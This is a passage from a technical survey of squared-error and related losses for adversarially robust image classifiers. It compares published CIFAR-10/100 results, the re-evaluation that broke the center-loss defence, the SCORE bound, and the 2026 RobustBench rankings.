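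|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 86.87 | 37.08 |
| 3 | Square | 87.31 | 40.46 |
| 7 | Cross-entropy | 84.50 | 41.88 |
| 7 | Square | 84.52 | 44.76 |

Square loss raised adversarial accuracy by about 3 points without reducing clean accuracy, and this time the gain remained under AutoAttack. However, the square-loss networks trained against the angle attack and the cross-entropy networks against ordinary PGD, so the comparison changed the training images as well as the loss.

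Measured robustness also depends on the stage of training. Adversarially trained networks undergo robust overfitting, where accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, trained the same architecture at the same limit with 10 attack steps and recorded AutoAttack accuracy at its peak and at the end of training. Liu tested two squared errors: one on the softmax probabilities, which is in effect the Brier loss, and one on the raw outputs with rescaled one-hot codes. The "step" schedule cuts the learning rate sharply twice, and the "cyclic" schedule raises and then lowers it smoothly.

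| Training loss | Step schedule, best | Step schedule, end | Cyclic schedule, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.88 | 41.07 | 45.19 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 48.43 | 44.73 | 48.04 |
| Square loss on raw outputs | 45.49 | 41.97 | 48.59 |

Hu and colleagues' 41.88% for cross-entropy is close to Liu's figure for the end of training and 6 points below Liu's peak. If Hu and colleagues also measured at the end, much of the 3-point gain may come from square loss overfitting less, in which case stopping cross-entropy training early would recover it. In Liu's runs, squared error on probabilities led cross-entropy by 3.7 points at the end of the step schedule but by only 0.6 at the peak.

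Square loss on raw outputs was fragile here too. Training failed at the default learning rate of 0.1, which Liu attributes to exploding gradients. With the starting rate cut to 0.001, the network's best result was 2.4 points below that of cross-entropy. Under the cyclic schedule, square loss on raw outputs had the best result, 48.59%. This was 3.4 points above cross-entropy under the same schedule, but 0.7 points above the best cross-entropy network from the step schedule. Stronger data augmentation and averaging the weights over training raised Liu's full square-loss recipe from 50.61% to 52.30%, a larger gain than the 0.7-point lead.

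## Training features toward fixed class centres

In 2019, two research groups blamed cross-entropy for adversarial examples. One argued that it leaves the decision boundary too close to the training data, and the other that it scatters examples of the same class too widely. Each proposed replacing it with a squared-error loss and reported large gains in robustness. One of the two defences failed when other researchers attacked it with a suitable objective. Nobody appears to have tested the other independently.

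### A tilted boundary

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. They adapt a result by Soudry and colleagues about where gradient descent on cross-entropy ends up when a linear boundary can separate the classes. The direction of $(w, b)$ approaches the solution that minimizes

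$$\lVert w \rVert^2 + b^2$$

while keeping every score at 1 or above for one class and at −1 or below for the other. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary furthest from the data, minimizes $\lVert w \rVert^2$ alone. The extra $b^2$ makes a large offset $b$ costly, and the classifier can reduce it by relying on input values that say nothing about the class.

Suppose the only training points are (11, 1) for the first class and (9, 1) for the second. The second coordinate is the same for both, so the best boundary is the vertical line at 10, which is a distance of 1 from each point. That line needs $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -10$, and the squares of the weights and bias sum to 101. Cross-entropy training instead leads to the boundary with $w = (1, -5)$ and $b = -5$, where the squares sum to 51. This boundary also separates the points, but it passes within 0.196 of each. Raising the second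 coordinate of the first point from 1 to 1.2 puts that point on the boundary.

The general theorem covers data that take a constant value $\Delta_k$ along each of several unused directions $k$. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin and $B$ the learned offset, the margin under cross-entropy is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

In the example this is $1/\sqrt{1+25}$, which matches the 0.196. The more unused directions there are, the worse the bound tends to get.

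The problem depends on the position of the data as well as on the loss. Subtracting the average point (10, 1) moves the two examples to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and cross-entropy then finds the best boundary. Nar and colleagues similarly observe that shifting all the points away from the origin can change the margin substantially.

They apply this to neural networks by treating the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the data for a linear classifier. In a four-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, this layer had 84 outputs, but with momentum training, its outputs for the training images varied in only two directions. With the Adam optimizer or batch normalization, 20 directions captured almost all the variation. Most directions were therefore unused, which is the theorem's condition for a poor margin.

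### Differential training

Nar and colleagues' remedy is to train on differences between examples of opposite classes. For a linear classifier, the loss on a pair is $\ln(1 + e^{-w \cdot (x - y)})$, with $x$ from one class and $y$ from the other. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so gradient descent never changes the second coordinate of $w$. They then compute the offset from the midpoint between the closest scores of the two classes. They prove that this procedure converges to the direction of the support vector machine's boundary.

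The same loss failed on neural networks. It did not produce a large margin in the input space, and they point out that a network can have a wide margin in its last layers while tiny changes to the input still cross it. A squared version did better:

$$\bigl(w \cdot \phi(x) - w \cdot \phi(y) - 1\bigr)^2$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the features. The loss pushes the two scores exactly 1 apart and penalizes any larger gap. Earlier work suggests that gradient descent on squared error tends to find networks that amplify input changes less, which may partly explain the loss's success.

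Nar and colleagues tested this loss on CIFAR-10's planes and horses. Both training methods fitted the training images perfectly, and accuracy on clean test images was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. Small PGD perturbations fooled the cross-entropy network, but most images needed large ones to fool the differentially trained network, which was also much more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They report the results under attack only as curves. The two classes give $5{,}000 \times 5{,}000$, or 25 million, training pairs, but training on a few percent of them was enough to reach a clean accuracy comparable to cross-entropy's.

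Rounding is an unlikely cause of the gap, because training holds the scores of the two classes only about 1 apart. PGD can fail for other reasons, though, and the evaluation included no transfer or query-based attacks. The comparison also changed both the pairing and the squared error at once. The method failed without the squared error, and no experiment tested ordinary square loss without the pairing, so the pairing may have contributed little.

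### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix a centre $\mu_k$ for each class before training and pull each image's feature vector $z$ toward the centre of its class $c$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

There is no softmax in training. At test time the network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

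The centres are 10 times the evenly spaced simplex codes that Hu and colleagues later used. The algorithm places the first centre along the first axis, then sets each later one coordinate by coordinate so that it makes the required angle with every earlier centre. With ten classes, any two centres are 14.9 apart, so features that sit exactly on their class centre must move 7.5 to change the predicted label.

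The centres come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018), by three of the same researchers. That paper models each class's features as a Gaussian cluster and shows that the expected distance from a point to the boundary with another class depends on the distance between the two clusters. Spreading the centres evenly keeps any two of them from being too close. The 2018 method still applied a softmax to the distances from the centres during training, and the 2019 paper's main change was to remove it.

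### Why softmax scatters the features

Pang and colleagues start from evidence that robust classifiers need many more training examples than ordinary classifiers do. Since the number of images is fixed, they try to pack the features of each class closely together, hoping that each example will have enough neighbours for robust learning.

Softmax cross-entropy doesn't pull features toward a fixed centre, because it depends only on the differences between logits. When one rival class dominates, the loss is roughly $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin over that rival. A loss of 0.01 means a margin of about 4.6, and in an ordinary network the features with that margin form a flat, unbounded sheet, so two images of the same class can have the same loss and be far apart. Lowering the loss further pushes the features outward. With the center loss, all features with a loss of 0.02 lie exactly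 0.2 from their centre, and lowering the loss moves them closer to it.

In their formal result, the density of features around a point under softmax losses depends on how many training images share both its true class and its highest-scoring wrong class, while under the center loss it depends on how many share its true class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, which gives about 1,300 images per class but fewer than two, on average, for each combination of true class and highest-scoring wrong class.

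Pang and colleagues' theorem about softmax assumes that the two classes have clusters of different widths. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to equal widths, and for that case they only remark that nothing in the loss controls how dense the features are. They also concede that batch normalization stops the features from drifting to infinity. The larger gap is that their argument concerns features, but an attacker changes pixels. A dense cluster protects an image only if small changes to its pixels cannot move its features out of the cluster.

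### The reported robustness

The main experiments used a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent after 50 steps of PGD. "Any" means the attacker tries to cause any error, and "chosen" means the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. The models in the last four rows were adversarially trained at 8/255, with the type of training attack in brackets.

| Training | Clean | 8/255, any | 8/255, chosen | 16/255, any | 16/255, chosen |
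|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | ≤1 | 2.6 | ≤1 |
| Center loss, random centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| Center loss | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 13.4 |
| Cross-entropy (chosen) | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Center loss (chosen) | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Cross-entropy (any) | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Center loss (any) | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

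On these figures, the center loss gives a quarter of the images some protection without adversarial training, while barely lowering clean accuracy. Evenly spaced centres beat random ones by about 6 points. A 110-layer network did even better, reaching 31.4% at 8/255, but the extra depth did not help cross-entropy.

Pang and colleagues recognized that attacks based on cross-entropy might work poorly against their networks, and they describe attacks adapted to the new loss. To cause any error, the attacker maximizes the distance between the input's features and the true class's centre, and to reach a chosen class, the attacker minimizes the distance to that class's centre. They also report that accuracy stopped falling after 50 steps, which shows that the search had converged but not that it was optimizing the right objective.

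Their results suggest that it wasn't. An untargeted attack, which accepts any error, should lower accuracy at least as much as a targeted attack, which aims for a particular class. Yet at 16/255 the center-loss network kept 17.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 13.4% under the targeted one. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255 the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. Maximizing the distance from the true centre has the same flaw as maximizing square loss on simplex codes.

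They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. At 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 57.0% with a batch of 128 points per estimate and to 37.0% with 8,192. They took the fall toward the PGD results as evidence against gradient masking. But SPSA used the same adapted objective as PGD, so both attacks could miss adversarial examples and still give similar results.

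The Carlini–Wagner attack used a better objective, the difference between the distances to the true centre and to the nearest other centre. The average $\ell_2$ change it needed was 0.07 for cross-entropy, 0.17 for the center loss, and 0.63 for cross-entropy with targeted adversarial training. The center loss more than doubled the change needed compared with plain cross-entropy, but a change of 0.17 spread evenly over a CIFAR image still alters each value by less than one brightness step out of 255.

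On images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the center-loss network reached 69.3% accuracy and the cross-entropy network 52.0%. Masked gradients can't explain that gap, but the baseline looks weak because Hu and colleagues' cross-entropy ResNet-18 kept about 90% accuracy at twice the stated noise level.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues included the center loss among the thirteen defences they attacked, to represent defences that replace softmax cross-entropy. They first found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. These values are roughly what negative squared distances would give, since two centres 14.9 apart have a squared distance of 222. With gaps that large, the gradient of softmax cross-entropy rounds to zero on many images.

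Dividing the logits by a large constant, which had worked against defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. One likely reason is that cross-entropy then pulls the features toward all nine rival centres at once. If an image starts at its own centre, these pulls together push the features straight through the origin, and they must travel 10 units before the label changes. Moving toward a single rival centre would change the label after only 7.5 units.

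Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimized the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, counting an image as broken if any attempt worked. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), which is not meaningfully better than an ordinary cross-entropy network.

The two papers disagree about whether the original tests used adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues write that the tests attacked cross-entropy on the softmax outputs and included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues say they used adapted attacks to get their PGD results for the center loss. Pang and colleagues' released code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, may explain the disagreement, because its default attack uses softmax cross-entropy and switching to an adapted objective requires editing a function in the CleverHans library by hand.

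Even if the published figures come from adapted attacks, they were too high. Those attacks used the same squared-distance objective for a chosen class as the attack that later broke the defence, but Pang and colleagues don't mention trying every wrong class on each image. An attack that fails with one target class may succeed with another.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper. All but one unnamed group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. So Pang and colleagues probably acknowledged this too, but they don't appear to have published a response, and the method's code page still describes it as one that can learn more robust models.

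The re-evaluation gives no figure for the adversarially trained networks. Their largest reported gain, 45.1% accuracy against 16.0% at 16/255, is hard to believe, because the center-loss network lost only 8 points when the perturbation limit doubled from 8/255. When the training attack aimed for any wrong class, the gain at 8/255 was 1.1 points, much less than many of the corrections Croce and Hein made to published results with AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many of the defences they studied made adversarial training less robust when the two were combined, because the training attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples.

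### Margins in features and margins in pixels

The center loss created wide gaps between the classes in feature space, but the attack crossed them with pixel changes whose $\ell_2$ norm was at most 1.74. For an image whose features started at its class centre, the network must have amplified the change by a factor of at least 4. The center loss doesn't limit this amplification, and squared error evidently didn't keep it small enough.

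This does not affect the theorem of Nar and colleagues, which concerns linear classifiers, but it weakens the step from the theorem to adversarial examples in deep networks. They are more careful on this point than their title suggests. They write that other well-known losses would probably also give poor margins, because none of these losses penalizes directions that the training data never use.

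An attacker can change an image in directions in which the training images don't vary, and a loss computed only on clean images has little control over how the network responds to those changes. Widening the margin in pixels directly would mean finding the smallest change to each training image that fools the network and then training on the changed image, which is a form of adversarial training.

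## Squared error in place of KL divergence in adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at each step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of a maximum over the images $x'$ that an attacker can reach from $x$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\bigl(p_\theta(x'), y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

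Here $p_\theta(x')$ is the network's forecast and $B(x)$ is the set of permitted images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with 10 steps of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The loss $\ell$ in this formula sets both the direction in which the attack moves the image and the direction in which training moves the weights. The two steps can use different losses. Hu and colleagues, for example, based the attack on the angle of the output and updated the weights with square loss. With two classes, all strictly proper losses lead to the same attack, so swapping one for another changes only the weight update. With ten classes, the swap also changes the attack.

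### TRADES

Many of the strongest networks use TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds a cross-entropy loss on the clean image to a penalty on how far the forecast moves under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\ln p_\theta(x)_c + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The label (the true class $c$) appears only in the first term. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The loss on the clean image is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226, so with $\beta = 6$ the total is 1.46. Standard adversarial training uses only the prediction on the attacked image, so its loss is 0.511. Raising $\beta$ generally makes the network more stable and less accurate on clean images.

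The attack inside TRADES maximizes a KL divergence that is zero at the clean image. Zero is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero, and the attack has to start from a random nearby point. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, so comparisons between versions of TRADES need a test as strong as AutoAttack.

### Why the usual robust error rewards flat forecasts

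Tianyu Pang, who also led the work on the center loss, proposed replacing the KL divergence with squared error. The argument of Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, starts from what the usual objective asks for. Write $q(x)$ for the true class probabilities of an image. Averaged over the possible labels, the robust error under cross-entropy becomes, in their version,

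$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\bigl(q(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The formula compares the forecast at the attacked image with the true probabilities at the original image. Forecasts that stay constant across $B(x)$ therefore have the lowest error, even if the true probabilities vary there.

In a simple example, there are only two inputs, equally common, and the attacker can turn either into the other. The true probability of the first class is 0.99 for one input and 0.6 for the other. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has a robust error of 0.82. A network that outputs 0.795 for both has a robust error of 0.14, the lowest possible.

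Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), moves the comparison to the attacked image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\bigl(q(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the example, the true probabilities now have an error of 0 and the flat forecast has an error of 0.19. Pang and colleagues showed the same effect with a small network on a one-dimensional problem whose true probabilities they knew. After training on 60,000 examples with SCORE, the network came close to the true curve, whereas with the usual robust error it learned one that was too smooth.

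They consider this mismatch one of the essential reasons why robust networks lose clean accuracy. The example gives less support to that claim, because the flat forecast still picks the right class for both inputs. Pang and colleagues also assume, for evaluation, that the most likely class never changes within $B(x)$. Under that assumption, the best forecast for a two-class problem always picks the right class. If the network gave the correct class a probability below one half anywhere, raising that probability would lower every term of the robust error in which it appears. With unlimited data, the flattening therefore distorts the probabilities without changing which class the network picks. The loss of accuracy must come from limited data, a limited network, or images whose true label changes within $B(x)$.

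Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small test with human viewers that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces against their best network no longer fit their original CIFAR-10 label.

### From SCORE to squared error

Nobody can minimize SCORE directly on photographs, because that requires knowing how the true probabilities change as pixel values change. Pang and colleagues tried estimating this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to train on. They then looked for a quantity they could minimize that would also limit SCORE.

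The triangle inequality provides one. A distance $D$ obeys it if a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so that

$$D\bigl(q(x'), p_\theta(x')\bigr) \le D\bigl(q(x'), q(x)\bigr) + D\bigl(q(x), p_\theta(x')\bigr)$$

Taking the worst case over $x'$ and averaging over images turns the left side into SCORE measured with $D$, written $S_D$, and the last term into the usual robust error measured with $D$, written $R_D$. The middle term becomes a constant $C$, which is the average over images of the largest distance between the true probabilities at $x$ and anywhere else in $B(x)$. The same argument run in the other direction gives a lower bound:

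$$|R_D - C| \le S_D \le R_D + C$$

Since $C$ depends only on the data, lowering the usual robust error lowers a ceiling on SCORE, without any need to know $q$.

The step fails for the KL divergence. With two classes, the divergence from a forecast of 0.5 for the first class to a forecast of 0.99 is 1.61, but the divergences from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 0.99 add up to only $0.51 + 0.14 = 0.65$.

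Squared error also breaks the triangle inequality, since covering 2 units at once costs 4 and covering them in two steps costs 2. But its square root is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which obeys it. Pang and colleagues extend the bound to such cases, and with squared error it reads $|S_D - C| \le \sqrt{R_{D^2}}$. The resulting version of TRADES is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lVert p_\theta(x) - y \rVert^2 + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \lVert p_\theta(x) - p_\theta(x') \rVert^2\Bigr]$$

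where $y$ is the one-hot label. The matching version of standard adversarial training is the Brier loss at the attacked image.

This derivation favors squared error over KL less than it first appears to, so the case for squared error rests on the experiments. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between two forecasts is at least half the square of their summed absolute differences. Pang and colleagues use this to derive a bound of the same form for the ordinary KL-based robust error. The new objective still compares the forecast at the attacked image with the label of the original image, so it too rewards flat forecasts. In the two-input example, squared error also selects 0.795 for both inputs.

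### Robust overfitting

Pang and colleagues use the lower bound $|R_D - C|$ to explain robust overfitting, the fall in accuracy on attacked test images late in adversarial training. The usual robust error, $R_D$, equals $C$ for a network that outputs the true probabilities, so a network that pushes $R_D$ below $C$ has moved away from those probabilities. In the two-input example, with Euclidean distance, $C$ is 0.55. The flat forecast has an $R_D$ of 0.28 and a SCORE of 0.28, while the true probabilities have a SCORE of 0.

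In their one-dimensional test, $C$ was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, until $R_D$ reached that value, and then rose while $R_D$ kept falling. They recommend stopping training before that point, but they don't claim the explanation is conclusive.

There are two reasons to doubt that it explains robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. First, the usual robust error keeps improving in the toy problem while SCORE gets worse, but in robust overfitting on real images the usual measure, accuracy against the original labels on attacked test images, gets worse. Second, more data would not help if the objective were at fault. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training with TRADES on extra images from a newer diffusion model, a type of image generator, eliminated robust overfitting. A shortage of training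 data is therefore more likely to be the main cause.

The loss does affect how severe the overfitting is. In Liu's runs without extra data, accuracy fell a little over half as much from its peak to the end of training with squared error on the probabilities as with cross-entropy. A plausible reason is that the squared-error gradient almost vanishes on attacked images whose true class has a probability near zero, so training pushes the network less to memorize them.

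### The ResNet-18 ablation

In their cleanest test, Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without additional images, using the same 10-step training attack and number of epochs (110) throughout, and $\beta = 6$ for TRADES. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of percent accuracy at 8/255 over five runs. For the clipped versions, they also applied a threshold to the loss values during training.

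| Training method | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
| Standard | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| Standard | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16 | 49.63 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14 | 49.57 ± 0.28 |

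In standard adversarial training, squared error raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and left clean accuracy about the same. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points, and the 0.3-point gain in robust accuracy is within the spread between runs. These gains are small, but they were measured under AutoAttack, which removed most of the advantage of square loss in networks trained only on clean images. They were also measured near each network's peak, because Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out attacked images. Liu also found a small lead at the peak.

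The ablation still changes more than the loss. The squared-error networks started from a learning rate of 0.05 and the KL networks from 0.1, and each group chose its checkpoint with a PGD attack on its own loss. An earlier round of tests at three learning rates helps here. It used standard adversarial training and a 10-step PGD attack:

| Loss | Rate 0.1, clean | Rate 0.1, PGD | Rate 0.05, clean | Rate 0.05, PGD | Rate 0.01, clean | Rate 0.01, PGD |
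|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 82.74 | 53.02 | 83.21 | 51.52 | 82.65 | 47.45 |
| Squared error | 80.59 | 54.63 | 83.38 | 54.01 | 81.43 | 51.13 |
| Euclidean distance | 75.91 | 52.16 | 77.98 | 52.74 | 78.45 | 51.13 |

Squared error gave higher accuracy under attack than KL at every learning rate, by 1.6 to 3.7 points, but lower accuracy on clean images at two of the rates. The plain Euclidean distance, which has the most direct theoretical support, did worse than squared error on clean images throughout, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the distance's sublinear growth. They used theory to identify a family of losses, then chose one by trial and error.

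As written, their objective also uses squared error inside the maximum, which changes both the training attack and the weight update. No experiment in the paper attacks with one loss and updates with the other, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from the attack, the update, or both.

### Larger networks and generated images

Pang and colleagues then trained wide residual networks with a million extra images, which a diffusion model had generated from the CIFAR training set. They compared these networks with a 2021 recipe by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues that pairs TRADES with the same generated images. They left out CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, because they suspected that its benefit depends on implementation details. RobustBench lists stronger results for the 2021 recipe, apparently with CutMix. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack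 accuracy at 8/255, and the squared-error networks use $\beta = 4$.

| Dataset and network | KL, no CutMix | Squared error, no CutMix | KL, as listed on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 | 87.33 / 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.57 / 63.74 | 88.54 / 64.20 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.08 / 31.40 | 62.41 / 32.06 |
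| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.99 / 33.65 | 63.56 / 34.64 |

Without CutMix, squared error improved clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8. Against the stronger baseline, it improved both measures only for the smaller CIFAR-10 network, and on CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy was 0.7 and 1.0 points lower. However, the squared-error networks trained for 400 epochs, while the baselines trained for 800 with twice the batch size, and Pang and colleagues expected longer training to improve their results.

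The choice of $\beta$ also makes the two losses harder to compare. If an attack cuts the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the KL divergence is 3.82 and the squared error is 1.58, so the same $\beta$ gives a weaker penalty under squared error. Pang and colleagues varied $\beta$ only for squared error. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, lowering it from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%.

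Ordinary TRADES can lose just as little robustness at a low $\beta$. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) lowered $\beta$ from 6 to 2 on a vision transformer, and clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 95.21% while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. They trained with far more generated images (50 million), so the extra clean accuracy that Pang and colleagues credit to squared error may come partly from combining generated data with a low $\beta$.

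Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robust accuracies. When Pang and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps and five restarts at increasingly large perturbation limits, accuracy fell to zero, as expected without gradient masking.

### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, RobustBench had no CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 entries from 2025 or 2026 at 8/255, so networks from 2023 and 2024 still led. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the models by Bartoldson, Wang and Cui at the same ranks in June as in April. The table shows the CIFAR-10 entries most relevant to the choice of loss. The last column gives each model's lowest robust accuracy under any known attack.

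| Rank | Model | Loss | Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | TRADES, $\beta=5$ | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | TRADES, $\beta=5$ | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 9 | Cui and colleagues | Decoupled KL | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| 10 | Wang and colleagues | TRADES, $\beta=5$ | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
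| 20 | Pang and colleagues | TRADES with squared error, $\beta=3$ | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 89.01 | 63.35 |
| 27 | Pang and colleagues | TRADES with squared error, $\beta=3$ | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 88.61 | 61.04 |

The entries missing from the top ten mostly modify an already robust network or combine one with an ordinary classifier. The second-placed model, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the leading network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. An adversarially trained network from the 2019 paper on the center loss ranks 81st, with 43.48%. That paper reported 55.0% under PGD at 8/255 for its best adversarially trained network.

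RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has the same pattern. Wang and colleagues are first with 42.66%, and Cui and colleagues' decoupled KL loss is fourth with 39.18%. The squared-error networks rank 12th and 22nd, with 33.05% and 31.08%.

Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than any entry on either list. On CIFAR-10, their largest vision transformer, trained with ordinary TRADES at $\beta = 3$, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, with $\beta = 5$, it reached 44.07% under AutoAttack. The model was not on RobustBench in April 2026.

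These rankings are weak evidence about the loss, because the leading networks also trained on up to 300 times as much generated data as the squared-error networks. Results from Pang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are more comparable, because both trained a WRN-28-10 on a million generated images with a batch size of 512 for 400 epochs. Pang and colleagues used squared error with $\beta = 4$ and got 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues used TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and got 91.12% and 63.35%. But Wang and colleagues also used a better image generator, and they credit the improvement to it.

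The decoupled KL loss, a reworked form of the KL term, allows another closely matched comparison. On CIFAR-10 it beat TRADES by 0.4 points of robust accuracy with the same network and number of generated images, but lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it led by 0.4 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Five runs by Wang and colleagues, with a smaller training set, had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy, so chance alone probably doesn't explain these leads. The leaderboard doesn't record whether the training schedules matched.

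Changes to data and scale have had much larger effects. On the same WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues improved from 63.35% to 67.31% by using 20 times as many generated images, a larger batch and a longer schedule. No listed network appears to combine squared error with the newer generated images. The trade-off that Pang and colleagues hoped to remove persists, since Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

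## Whether a proper loss can target robust error

Adversarial training minimizes a worst-case loss, but its purpose is to lower the robust error (1 minus the robust accuracy). For ordinary error, a low enough cross-entropy or Brier loss guarantees an error rate close to the best possible. For robust error, neither loss gives that guarantee on every problem. Some other losses do, but models trained with them don't estimate class probabilities.

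### Consistent surrogates

An error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training minimizes a different loss, called a surrogate. A surrogate is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate does too. This definition assumes unlimited data and allows any classifier.

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both consistent for ordinary error, and with two classes the proof is short. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of the first class at some input and $p$ the forecast. The best decision picks whichever class has a probability above one half, and picking the other class raises the error rate at that input by $|2\eta - 1|$. This mistake requires $p$ and $\eta$ to lie on opposite sides of one half, so the extra error is at most $2|p - \eta|$. The excess Brier loss is $2(p-\eta)^2$, and by Pinsker's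 inequality the excess log loss is at least as large. Averaging over inputs gives the same bound for both losses:

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 allows at most 20 points of extra error, and an excess loss of 0.0002 allows at most 2.

### The counterexample

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) showed that this guarantee fails under attack for every convex loss on the margin. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapted that argument into a simple example. Two equally likely classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius $R$, and the attacker can move any input by up to $2R$, so it can move any point in the ball to any other.

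The classifier outputs a number $f(x)$ and predicts the first class if $f(x)$ is positive and the second class otherwise. If $f(x)$ is 0 everywhere, it always predicts the second class. It is right half the time, and the attacker can't change its predictions, so its robust error is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the input is independent of the class.

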